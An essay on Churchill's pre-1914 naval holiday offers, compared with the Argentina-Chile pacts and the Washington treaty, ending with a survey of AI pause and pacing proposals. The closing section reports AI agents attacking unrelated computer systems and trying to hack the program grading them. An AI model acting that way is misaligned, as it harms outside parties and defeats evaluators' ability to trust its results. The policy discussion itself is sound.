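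Lepsius and colleagues blame Britain for letting the opportunity pass. Grey told Goschen on 5 March that he had no intention of responding with a naval agreement. He had heard indirectly that Lichnowsky hoped he would not bring up naval spending, and he feared that the German navy's press bureau would accuse him of applying pressure. The editors find these reasons unconvincing and suspect that Grey was really worried about France and Russia. But Jagow had asked the same committee to "let sleeping dogs lie" and avoid discussing the relative strength of the two fleets, which weakens their case because it does not look like an invitation to negotiate. Langhorne notes that after Churchill's March speech, Jagow told Goschen he was sorry that public interest in the question might now revive.

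Bethmann Hollweg had already stopped a new increase in the German fleet. In December 1912 the Kaiser wanted bills to enlarge both the army and the navy, and he told his naval advisers to start working on the press. On 4 January 1913 he ordered Tirpitz to prepare for a steady rate of three capital ships a year. The next day Bethmann Hollweg told the Kaiser that he planned a very large army bill, costing 300 to 400 million marks, and asked him to give up the extra ships for the sake of relations with Britain. The Kaiser agreed. Bethmann Hollweg accepted the three-ship rate in principle but postponed it to the following year. He made his Reichstag statement about the naval holiday in the speech that introduced the army bill.

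The holiday still had some financial appeal. At twenty marks to the pound, the rate Müller used, the savings Churchill had promised Germany came to nearly 120 million marks, or 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of the army bill as Bethmann Hollweg first described it. Müller thought Churchill had timed the offer with the cost of the army in mind.

The holiday offered Germany little that it did not already have. Both navies were publicly content with a ratio of 16 to 10, which a holiday was supposed to leave unchanged. Relations with Britain were improving anyway. Germany had added no ships to its naval law since 1912, so it had given Churchill no new reason to carry out his threat to build two ships for every one Germany added. Accepting could also have been politically risky for Bethmann Hollweg at home. He had just persuaded the Kaiser not to speed up the building programme, and would have had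 to ask him to suspend part of it. This is an inference, but it would explain why Bethmann Hollweg did so little with the offer even though he wanted less naval spending.

The navy kept asking for more. Later in February 1914 Tirpitz told the Reichstag that Germany needed additional ships to show the flag abroad. The Spectator (1914) regarded this as practically the programme of the Navy League. According to Maurer, who draws on the historian David Stevenson, Tirpitz wanted another 150 to 200 million marks that spring to make the fleet readier for war. Bethmann Hollweg again resisted him.

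### Could anyone in Berlin have accepted?

Maurer blames the Kaiser and Tirpitz. In his view, their attachment to the fleet had led Germany into a strategic trap, and Churchill was offering a way out. He describes Bethmann Hollweg and the Foreign Office as willing to use battleships as bargaining chips. If he is right, a government in which the chancellor controlled the navy might have taken up the offer.

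Langhorne puts more weight on the conflict between the two countries' foreign policies. He argues that neither Haldane's visit nor the co-operation over the Balkans changed the basic position on naval questions. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and Britain would not. On this view, Tirpitz's dismissal would not have been enough, because Bethmann Hollweg would still have wanted a political concession that Britain could not make.

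Bethmann Hollweg's conduct fits Langhorne's account somewhat better. He dismissed the 1912 speech as readily as the Kaiser did, and when Churchill called the holiday practicable in 1913, he privately disagreed in a three-word marginal note. But the note is too short to show whether he thought the holiday impracticable in itself or only under this Kaiser and with this naval secretary.

If the German navy was running out of money, as Seligmann and Epkenhans describe, we might expect Tirpitz to have welcomed a year in which Britain gave up four ships and he gave up two. He may have doubted that the Reichstag would let him start building again, though the sources do not state this. Churchill's promise that Britain would stop when Germany did could not assure him that German building would resume.

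## Was Churchill sincere, and could Berlin have told?

According to *A Naval Holiday*, the Morning Post's correspondent reported after the Manchester speech that more people in Berlin were coming to believe Churchill was trying to make himself popular. Some people in London thought the same. They were confusing whether Churchill expected Germany to accept with whether Britain would have held back its ships if Germany had accepted. A minister could expect a refusal, and even find it useful, but still keep his word if Germany accepted. To decide whether to stop building, a German government only needed to know whether he would keep his word.

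### What Churchill wrote in private

Churchill had opposed naval spending before he ran the navy. Sondhaus shows in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that in 1908 Churchill and David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, led the "little navy" Liberals in the Cabinet. When the Admiralty asked for at least four capital ships and preferably six, they insisted on a maximum of four. That August Churchill said in a speech that the British and German peoples had "nothing to fight about". Maurer argues that the German fleet's continued growth changed Churchill's mind about the danger, though he still did not think war inevitable.

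Churchill was already considering mutual cuts a month before his first offer. He complained to Fisher on 19 February 1912, in a letter printed in *The World Crisis, Volume 1* (Churchill, 1923), that Britain had "no means of bargaining with our competitors". He thought a fixed programme would provide a means, and that Britain and Germany could always "agree upon proportionate reductions" within limits. Fisher wanted two British ships for every extra German one, so Churchill had no reason to feign an interest in reductions to please him.

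Six months later Churchill wrote to the newspaper editor J. L. Garvin that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". The two letters are compatible if he meant to get so far ahead that Germany would settle, which is how Maurer understands his policy. But such a settlement would have confirmed Britain's lead, and a German who read the letter to Garvin would have found little goodwill in it.

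On 24 October 1913, six days after the Manchester speech, Churchill wrote to Grey that it was "a profound British interest to procure a halt", and that Britain should not let the discussion be "stifled just because it is unwelcome to the ruling classes in Germany". The letter was private, although Churchill needed Grey's support. The second remark suggests that he hoped to reach Germans other than the Kaiser and Tirpitz, as Tirpitz feared.

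His persistence in making three offers in nineteen months is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a minister who wanted a German refusal to show his critics would also have needed to renew the offer from time to time.

Churchill did once apply his rule of answering German cuts with larger British ones. He writes that Britain "sacrificed" two hypothetical ships in answer to the battleship Tirpitz had given up. German officials could see this in the published figures. However, all three ships had existed only in plans, and the Malayan battleship soon added one back to the number British yards would begin.

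### Opposition in London

The Foreign Office's senior officials did not want a naval agreement. Sir Arthur Nicolson, its permanent head, wrote in July 1912 that he now devoted his "whole efforts" to preventing any understanding with Germany. Langhorne quotes this letter and an earlier one in which Nicolson feared that such talks would offend France and Russia. Sir Eyre Crowe, an assistant under-secretary, wrote in February 1914 that Germany would not negotiate honestly and that dealing with "so unscrupulous an adversary" was highly dangerous.

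British officials in Berlin objected that the offers didn't work. Goschen thought carrying out the threats of 1912 would do more to slow German building than the offers. He also thought Britain should say it would borrow if necessary to stay ahead. Henderson warned in November 1913 that repeating the proposal would help the Germans who wanted a bigger navy.

Arthur Lee, who spoke for the Conservatives on the navy, saw "almost insuperable obstacles" to a holiday. The National Review, a Conservative monthly, called Churchill "the mountebank at the Admiralty". Other critics thought it undignified to repeat an offer Germany had rejected, and feared Germans would conclude that Britain was tiring of the naval race. When Goschen reported the Kaiser's request for silence in July 1913, King George V noted that he entirely agreed with the Kaiser, his cousin.

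Grey was less hostile than his officials. Maurer mentions in a note that Grey sided with Churchill that July, which cleared the way for the Manchester speech. But Grey never turned the naval holiday into a diplomatic proposal, so Berlin heard it from one minister while the Foreign Office, which would have had to negotiate it, mostly hoped it would fail.

### The fight over the 1914 estimates

The radicals in Churchill's own party were the most likely to welcome a holiday. Annual naval spending had risen by more than £18 million under the Liberals, and Lloyd George called the arms competition "organised insanity". A deputation from the Manchester Liberal Federation visited Churchill in the month of the Manchester speech, according to the Churchill Archive's *The Origins of The First World War*. Lord Esher, an influential adviser on defence, wrote on 26 October that Churchill had been "playing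 to the radical gallery". Esher thought it inconceivable that such a clever man had expected a favourable reply.

A month later the Treasury and the Admiralty failed to agree on the next year's naval budget and sent the dispute to the Cabinet. Churchill wanted four new battleships and more money for oil, which the newest ships burned instead of coal. He also wanted to begin three of the four early, to make up for the ships the Canadian Senate had refused to fund. By his own account, he was at first almost alone in the Cabinet. The budget took up most or all of fourteen Cabinet meetings over nearly five months. Margot Asquith, the prime minister's wife, urged Lloyd George not to "let Winston have too much money", in a letter quoted by the International Churchill Society (2015).

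On 18 December Churchill told Asquith that he would resign if the Cabinet cut the number of new battleships below four. The senior admirals on the Board of Admiralty were ready to resign too. Asquith put off the decision until January, and meanwhile Lloyd George criticised arms spending in a newspaper interview. By then the government was in such trouble over Home Rule for Ireland that it could hardly risk losing the whole Board. The Cabinet eventually accepted estimates of £52.5 million. Churchill gave up three small cruisers and twelve torpedo boats, and promised a substantial reduction the following year.

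He did use Germany's refusals in this fight. In the paper he wrote over Christmas to restate the Admiralty's case, he said, "Every suggestion of arrest or limitation has been brushed aside." Radicals who wanted fewer ships could not easily say he had not tried. Goschen wrote in his diary in March 1914 that the Germans called the holiday unworkable, but he thought their real difficulty was that they couldn't very well accept the offer and might later have their refusal held against them.

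This shows that a refusal was useful to Churchill, as Esher's remark implied, but not that he would have broken his word if Germany had accepted. Acceptance would have helped him more, because he could then have met the radicals' demands without weakening Britain's position against Germany.

The letter of 18 December is better evidence of what he would have done. Two months after offering to postpone four ships if Germany postponed two, he told Asquith that "no reduction or postponement beyond the year" was possible. This did not contradict his offer, because he was refusing to postpone alone. He based his refusal on four commitments. Two of them, his public declarations and the 16:10 standard, depended on what Germany built. A German holiday would not have removed the other two, which were the Cabinet's decision to match the Austrian fleet in the Mediterranean and his obligations to Sir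 Robert Borden, the Canadian prime minister. Those two correspond to the exemptions in the Manchester speech, which suggests that he meant the exemptions as seriously as the offer.

### The visit to Kiel

In the spring of 1914 Churchill had a chance to talk to Tirpitz in person. At Easter, Cassel passed on a message from Albert Ballin, head of the Hamburg-America shipping line and a friend of the Kaiser, who wished Churchill could come to the regatta at Kiel, which a British squadron was due to visit. Ballin said Tirpitz would never let the chancellor settle naval questions but would like to discuss them with his English colleague.

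On 20 May Churchill sent Asquith and Grey a list of subjects for such a talk. He put the holiday first. He wrote that he did "not expect any agreement" on it, but wanted to remove misunderstandings "in case circumstances should ever render it admissible". He also hoped to discuss a limit on the size of capital ships, the stationing of more ships abroad, and visits by each country's attachés to the other's dockyards. He asked his colleagues not to dismiss the plan, in view of the strong feeling about naval spending and his own difficulties. Maurer infers that if Churchill could not persuade the Germans, he meant to use their refusal against his critics.

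Churchill had just promised the Cabinet a smaller budget for the following year, so either an agreement or another refusal would have been useful to him. The rest of his list is harder to explain if he wanted a refusal, since Tirpitz himself had suggested limiting the size of ships, and attachés had visited dockyards freely until a few years earlier. Churchill also wanted a "non-committal, friendly conversation", and only if Tirpitz would not resent it. He later published the memorandum as proof of his good intentions, but he had written it for two colleagues who could stop him.

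The Kaiser did not want to discuss limitation, but he wanted the squadron to come, and he had his brother Prince Henry tell Goschen that Churchill was officially invited. Grey wrote on Goschen's telegram, "This will never do at the present moment." Less than two weeks earlier, Churchill had told Grey that a visit was impracticable. Grey feared that a meeting would do more harm than good and suggested that the naval attachés begin talks instead. Maurer thinks Grey was also protecting his control of foreign policy. Asquith supported Grey, and the squadron went without Churchill.

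The meeting would probably have failed anyway, since neither the Kaiser nor Tirpitz had changed his mind. But it was Churchill's only attempt to discuss a holiday directly with Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, and Churchill's own government blocked the meeting.

### Did Britain want all four battleships?

Some historians believe that by 1914 the Admiralty was preparing to replace some of its planned battleships with submarines. If so, Britain would have given up less in a holiday than it appeared to.

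Nicholas Lambert argued this in a 1995 article on British naval policy in 1913 and 1914, listed in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* under the subtitle "Financial Limitations and Strategic Revolution". The article builds on his theory that Fisher wanted submarines and destroyers to defend the narrow seas around Britain. These vessels would cost less than battleships, and their torpedoes would make those waters too dangerous for large enemy ships. The battleships could then protect the empire. In Lambert's account, Churchill was about to carry out much of Fisher's plan when war broke out.

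Christopher Bell accepts that the Admiralty planned to replace some battleships in the 1914 programme with torpedo craft, but he rejects Lambert's explanation. According to Capet (2013), Bell argues that the plan was part of a conservative strategy. The International Churchill Society (2014) reports his view that Churchill wanted submarines mainly for the Mediterranean and still insisted on a lead over Germany in capital ships.

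Other historians also doubt that a revolution was under way. Seligmann (2015), in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, objects that Lambert dismisses as smokescreens any documents that contradict his theory, and points out that the Admiralty dropped no battleships in favour of submarines in 1914. War began that August, however, so this does not settle what the Admiralty intended. Buckey (2013), in *Forging the Shaft of the Spear of Victory*, concludes that dreadnoughts were still Britain's main defence in July 1914 and were likely to remain so.

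The historian Robin Prior found that Churchill's draft memoirs mention replacing two battleships of the 1914 programme with smaller vessels. If Churchill had already decided on this when he offered to hold back four ships for Germany's two, he was really offering two for two. The timing makes this doubtful, since his minute to the Sea Lords about a paper by Fisher on submarines is dated 25 December 1913 (Churchill Archives Centre, 1913), two months after the Manchester speech and a week after he had threatened to resign over the four ships. The plan may well have affected how he saw a holiday by the time of the Kiel memorandum. In July 1914 an MP asked him whether submarines and aircraft would change the policy of building battleships, and he declined to deal with so large an issue in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1914).

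Even if Britain did not need all four ships, Germany would not necessarily have had reason to distrust the offer. Churchill would have given up less by keeping his promise, so he would have had less reason to break it. But agreeing to give up unwanted ships would have been poor evidence of goodwill.

### Costly signals

Political scientists study this problem as costly signalling. An act is a costly signal if an insincere party would lose too much by imitating it. If Churchill would have given the same speech whether his offer was sincere or tactical, the speech could not help Berlin tell which it was.

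By Bayes' rule, Berlin's new odds that Churchill was sincere should equal its old odds multiplied by how many times as likely a sincere minister was as a tactical one to do what he did. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Berlin began with odds of one to three. If both kinds of minister were certain to make the speech, hearing it would not change the odds. If a sincere minister were five times as likely as a tactical one to hold back a ship first, seeing him do so would raise the odds to five to three.

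In a 1997 article on signalling in foreign policy, James Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to make a statement believable. The leader can sink costs by spending money upfront that he cannot recover, for example to mobilise troops. Or he can tie his hands by making a commitment that will lose him support at home if he breaks it. Fearon was mainly concerned with threats. Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to reassurance in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. Kydd argued that a state should make a concession large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would not risk it, but small enough that a trustworthy state still would. One of his examples is Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to withdraw Soviet forces from Eastern Europe without waiting for NATO to do the same.

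Neither Fearon nor Kydd was writing about the naval holiday, so applying their ideas to Churchill is an inference. The clearest signal of sincerity would have been for Britain to drop a ship before Germany did. When a Conservative MP said in March 1913 that Britain was building at sixteen to ten, Churchill interrupted with "Eighteen to ten" (Hansard), which matches the published programmes of 25 ships to 14. His formula called for 60 per cent more ships than the twelve in Germany's old programme, plus two for each of the two ships Germany had added, or slightly more than 23 in total. Counting only new ships, he could have given up one and still met his standard.

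Delaying a ship briefly would have been less convincing than cancelling one, because Britain could gain from waiting. Fisher had advised Churchill in February 1912 to put off each ship until the last possible moment, see what the rival had begun, and then build something better. An insincere First Lord might have delayed a ship for that reason alone, but he would have been much less likely to cancel one, since that would have angered the Conservatives and the admirals with no certainty that Germany would respond.

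By the end of 1913 Churchill could not have sent such a signal either. The admirals were ready to resign if the Cabinet cut even one of the four ships, and he had promised Borden extra ships. These constraints would have stopped a sincere minister as well as one making the offer for tactical reasons, so the absence of the signal is weak evidence about which he was.

Churchill had to some extent made it hard for himself to back out. In August 1913 he told the Commons that his March statement gave the "views and wishes of His Majesty's Government" (Hansard). If Germany had stopped building and Britain had carried on, Lloyd George and the radicals would have had an excellent case for refusing the money. The more Churchill had made the offer to please the radicals, the harder it would have been for him to go back on it. But this protected Germany only while the Liberals held office. An election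 was due by the end of 1915 or soon after, and the Conservatives had never accepted the idea of a naval holiday.

None of the three speeches meets Kydd's test, because Britain would have given up nothing until Germany stopped. The first came closest to binding Churchill, because its rule was simple enough that anyone could see whether he kept it. The October 1913 offer had so many exemptions and conditions that a tactical minister could have made it with little fear of having to carry it out.

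The private evidence makes it more likely than not that Churchill would have kept his side of a pause if Germany had agreed to one, within the exemptions he had named, and that he expected to benefit if Germany refused. Berlin could not read his letters to Fisher and Grey, but it could have asked the Foreign Office for exact terms. The Cabinet would then have had to adopt the offer or disown it.

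## Why were other naval holidays accepted?

Two other naval holidays of the period became signed agreements. Argentina and Chile stopped enlarging their navies under pacts of May 1902. In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that halted most construction of capital ships for ten years. In both cases governments gave up ships they had already begun and at the same time dealt with the political quarrels behind the race, neither of which Churchill had offered to do.

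### Argentina and Chile, 1902

Argentina and Chile disagreed about their border in the Andes. An 1881 treaty had left it unclear whether the line followed the highest peaks or the watershed, and in the south the two are sometimes more than 100 kilometres apart, according to Lacoste's *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*. In 1898 the two governments submitted the question to British arbitration, but they kept buying warships from European yards while they waited. By 1901 Argentina had four modern armoured cruisers and had ordered two more. Chile responded by ordering two fast battleships, paying for them partly out of its gold reserve.

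Argentina and Chile had both borrowed heavily, and bankers would not lend to Chile until the crisis was over. British investors owned much of the region's railway system, so the British government pressed both sides to settle. The Spectator (1902) suggested that the two countries hoped to attract English and French capital for public works.

Chile and Argentina signed the pacts in Santiago on 28 May 1902. The text, in the Chilean collection *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina*, credits the naval convention to the "initiative and good offices" of the British government. Each country gave up the warships it was building and agreed to buy no others for the time being. They also agreed to reduce their existing fleets to a "reasonable equivalence" within a year. For five years neither could enlarge its navy without giving the other eighteen months' notice, though they exempted coastal defences, including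 submarines.

A separate treaty made the British government the arbitrator of future disputes for ten years, with Switzerland as a substitute. If the two countries could not agree on what "equivalence" meant, the arbitrator would decide. Churchill's offers provided no arbitrator for the disputes over terms that Lichnowsky expected.

The pacts gave Chile, which had fallen slightly behind at sea, near-equality with Argentina's navy and a declaration that Argentina would not meddle in other countries' affairs. Chile had still not signed final peace treaties with Peru and Bolivia after defeating them in the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), and some politicians in Buenos Aires wanted Argentina to intervene. Lacoste concludes that the declaration let Chile finish its settlements undisturbed.

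The pacts had opponents in both countries. Estanislao Zeballos, a former Argentine foreign minister, campaigned against them in the newspaper La Prensa, while former president Bartolomé Mitre supported peace in La Nación. In Chile, five or six deputies dragged out the debate in the lower house for 51 days. To calm the critics, the two governments declared in July that neither would have to sell existing ships, since it could disarm some instead. They added that Chile would keep the fleet it needed in the Pacific, and Argentina the fleet it needed in the Atlantic and the River Plate. The Chilean deputies then approved the naval convention by 53 votes to 13, and the Argentine deputies approved the pacts by 62 to 5.

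King Edward VII issued his boundary award on 20 November 1902 (United Nations, *The Cordillera of the Andes Boundary Case (Argentina, Chile)*), and both countries accepted it. They partly disarmed two Argentine cruisers and one Chilean battleship. Britain bought the two unfinished Chilean battleships, and Japan bought two other Argentine cruisers, which it used against Russia within months. The convention barred the sale of ships to any country in dispute with Argentina or Chile, but it did not require either to destroy any.

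The restraint lasted about five years. Brazil, which was not a party to the agreement, adopted a large naval programme in 1904 and then ordered dreadnoughts. Argentina and Chile ended the naval limits a few months early, and both later ordered dreadnoughts.

### Hughes names the ships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading into a new naval race. Britain still had the largest fleet, but the ships the United States was building would probably have given it a stronger one within a few years. President Warren Harding invited the main naval powers to Washington. On 12 November 1921 his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing a naval holiday of at least ten years and listing the ships each country should give up. Most delegates had expected a welcoming speech. Dickinson College's *Washington Naval Conference* (2020) describes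 a stunned audience that included Congress and some four hundred journalists.

The speech and the written proposal, published as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), give the following figures:

| | New ships to give up | Of these, already begun | Older ships to scrap | Ships to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 | 0 | 19 | 22 |
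| Japan | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Hughes offered Britain and Japan much better terms than Churchill's five ships for three. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its fifteen new ships, and some were over 80 per cent complete. Britain would lose four ships it had ordered but not begun.

He based the plan on the strength each navy already had, including the progress made on unfinished ships. According to Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, he feared that demands would keep growing if each country argued from its own needs. Stopping work on unfinished ships also avoided the problem Müller had seen in Britain's crowded yards.

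Hughes said that no naval power should be expected to make sacrifices alone, and the United States would scrap nothing until the others had agreed. But he made a formal proposal with exact numbers, whereas Britain never sent one to Berlin.

### What the treaty allowed

The final treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), kept most of the plan. Apart from a few listed exceptions, no signatory could begin building a capital ship until November 1931. After that, countries could replace old ships up to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese totals give the 5:5:3 ratio for which the treaty is best known. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

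One of the exceptions was the Mutsu, a Japanese battleship partly paid for by public collections. Hughes had listed her for scrapping, but Japan insisted on keeping her and gave up an older ship, the Settsu. To keep the balance, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, and in exchange the two countries scrapped six older ships.

Several of the treaty's clauses closed gaps that German officials had complained about before the war. The treaty counted the British Empire as a single navy, and Borden signed it for Canada. Signatories had to tell each other about any warship built in their yards for an outside country, and could not seize such ships in wartime. Britain had seized the Turkish battleships that worried Müller in August 1914. The British signatories included Lord Lee of Fareham, by then First Lord of the Admiralty, who had doubted that Churchill's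 holiday could work when he was still Arthur Lee.

The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and would then continue until two years after any party gave notice to end it. A country at war could suspend most of its obligations.

### Why Japan accepted three-fifths

The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. At a ratio of ten to seven, the American fleet would fall just short of that margin, and at ten to six it would exceed it. The American navy's General Board wanted a ratio of two to one.

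Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted a 60 per cent ratio in return for limits on American and British bases. The treaty froze fortifications and naval bases in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups. It exempted Hawaii, and Singapore was outside the area it covered. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that without stronger bases in the western Pacific, the United States and Britain would find it hard to send naval forces there early in a war. The limits therefore gave Japan some of the protection that Kato's planners had hoped to get from a higher ratio.

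Hughes gave up little by making the concession, because two senators on the American delegation, Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, had said there was no chance that Congress would pay for the bases the navy wanted. But it mattered a good deal to Japan. Kato told the British delegate Arthur Balfour that people there saw rumoured spending on the Philippines and Guam "as an American menace". Fifteen years later the Japanese government apparently still valued the concession. A U.S. State Department record from 1936 mentions Japanese inquiries about renewing the clause on fortifications, though Japan had by then rejected the ratio.

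Japan also had reason to fear what would happen without a deal. According to Markle, as much as a third of its national budget was going into naval construction. On 1 December 1921 Kato warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a race would probably leave Japan with less than 60 per cent of American strength. Japan's alliance with Britain was also about to lapse. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, a December telegram, reports that the foreign minister, Uchida, had told the emperor's Privy Council that Japan must not be isolated. Uchida expected to replace the alliance with an agreement among Japan, Britain, the United States and France, and the four countries signed one that month.

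The same telegram also shows that the Japanese government, unlike Berlin, had taken the decision on the ratio away from its naval experts and left it to the delegation to settle as part of the wider agreement. Kato was both navy minister and chief negotiator, and he wanted a deal, which Tirpitz had not.

Without a naval holiday, the United States would have had to finish an expensive fleet, and Congress was reluctant to fund the bases the fleet needed. Britain was deeply in debt after the war and would have had to match fifteen new American ships or accept second place. Agreeing to equality with the United States meant giving up its naval supremacy, but it would probably have lost that in a race anyway.

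### American codebreaking

Hughes could read some of Japan's instructions. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a secret American codebreaking office often called the Black Chamber, had broken the code Japanese diplomats were using. On 28 November 1921 it intercepted a cable listing Tokyo's preferences in order. Kato should try for a ratio of 10:7, then 10:6.5. If both failed, he could accept 10:6, provided Japan kept the Mutsu and obtained a reduction or freeze of Pacific defences. He was to avoid Hughes's original plan if he could. The eventual treaty closely matched the third choice.

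Accounts differ on how much this helped Hughes. The U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* argues that knowing the lowest ratio Japan would take put the United States in a powerful position. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) says the decoded messages were of "mixed importance", since some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but agrees that they helped the Americans hold Japan to its minimum. Markle thinks they mainly confirmed a plan that Hughes had made before the conference and hardly changed.

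The ambassador's reports support Markle. By 23 November, five days before the bureau intercepted the cable, the ambassador had concluded from conversations in Tokyo that great concessions to Kato were unnecessary. The codebreaking probably made it easier for Hughes to hold out for 10:6, but Japan's reasons for accepting that ratio did not depend on the codebreaking.

### Cruisers, carriers and the end of the system

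Hughes had also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan three-fifths as much. The conference did not adopt these totals because France would not accept the submarine limits, and Britain then refused to limit the ships it needed to hunt submarines. The treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and to guns no larger than 8 inches, but it did not limit how many cruisers a country could have.

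All five navies soon began building cruisers to those maximums, about 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and some Japanese ships exceeded the permitted weight. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruiser numbers but ended without agreement, because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer large ones.

The treaty also let countries convert some of the capital ships they were giving up into aircraft carriers. The United States converted two battle cruisers, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga. Hughes had listed both Japanese ships for scrapping, and twenty years after his speech they took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Naval experts in 1921 still measured a navy's strength by its capital ships, and the treaty might have controlled carriers more tightly if they had foreseen how important carriers would become.

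In the London Naval Treaty of April 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan extended the holiday in capital ships from 1931 to the end of 1936 and agreed to give up nine more capital ships. They also finally limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan could have about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in cruisers with 8-inch guns, about 70 per cent in smaller cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. France and Italy did not accept these limits. Many Japanese naval officers were furious, and a nationalist shot and fatally wounded the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, whose government had pushed the treaty through.

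Germany was outside the Washington system, although the 1919 peace treaty restricted its navy separately. Germany built the Deutschland, an unusually powerful armoured ship, within those restrictions, and France responded by starting a battle cruiser in 1932. As with Brazil in South America, a country outside the agreement had given a member a reason to build.

By then the Japanese navy was determined to end the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and in January 1936 it left another conference in London after the other powers refused it equality. The limits expired at the end of that year, and Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937.

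### Comparing the three cases

The entries below are the author's judgments. Chile counts as the side behind in 1902, although its navy nearly matched Argentina's. In 1922 Japan was behind, and the United States counts as the leader because it was building the most.

| | Argentina and Chile, 1902 | Churchill's offers, 1912–13 | Washington, 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the side behind received | Near-equality at sea and an Argentine promise not to interfere | Fewer new British ships, with the ratio unchanged | A freeze on rival bases, the Mutsu, and an end to a race it expected to lose |
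| Who made the offer | Britain, as mediator | A British minister, in speeches | The American government, at an official conference |
| Did the leader give up ships already begun? | Yes, two | No | Yes, thirteen of fifteen |
| Were third countries bound? | No | No; Churchill made it a condition in October 1913 | Partly: France and Italy, but not Germany or the Soviet Union |
| Was there a treaty? | Yes | No | Yes |

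Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The two successful holidays shared several features that Churchill's offers lacked, and any one of them, or none, might explain the outcome. The last row is also partly a result of success, since a treaty exists only if the parties agree to one. Outside conditions differed too. Chile and Argentina were running out of credit in 1902, and the governments that met in Washington had just been through a world war. Germany in 1913 was under less pressure, though its navy was short of money.

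More cases would complicate the pattern. The Geneva conference of 1927 began with an official American invitation and still failed. The lessons people drew from Washington also changed. The historian Ernest May notes that in the 1920s people saw it as an example of how bold risk-taking could advance disarmament, but they judged it more harshly after Japan went to war with the other signatories.

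## Who has proposed a mutual AI pause, and how have Washington and Beijing answered?

Most of the people who have proposed stopping or slowing AI are researchers, campaigners and company executives, who cannot commit the United States or China to anything. Churchill, by contrast, was a minister, and Hughes spoke for the American government in 1921. By early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had publicly proposed a pause to the other.

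### Proposals to stop development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement asking for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not mention the United States or China, or explain how anyone would enforce the ban. Developers could still improve their models up to the level of superintelligence. As with any limit based on what a model can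 do, they might not know in time that they were about to exceed it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have drafted an international agreement that covers enforcement. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that limited the size of training runs and banned research leading towards superintelligence. People could still use today's AI applications. Because the members would not trust one another, they would have to locate and monitor existing AI chips. Governments would introduce the restrictions in stages and keep them until developers could build superintelligence safely. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

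The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four domestic options. The first and simplest is for the US government to order American companies to temporarily stop improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. The group thinks Washington could do this now with almost no preparation, although preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. It also thinks the domestic options, with some changes, are promising for an international agreement.

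### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the risk that AI systems will soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. It says that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, so that governments and companies have the option to gain time. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories were asking for the ability to slow AI development, not for a pause, and that they did not all agree with one another.

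Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the signatories. On 12 September he published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. The first was recursive self-improvement, which he believed had been making AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. The second was a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

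He proposed pacing rather than a pause, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that even an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

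The plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
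3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

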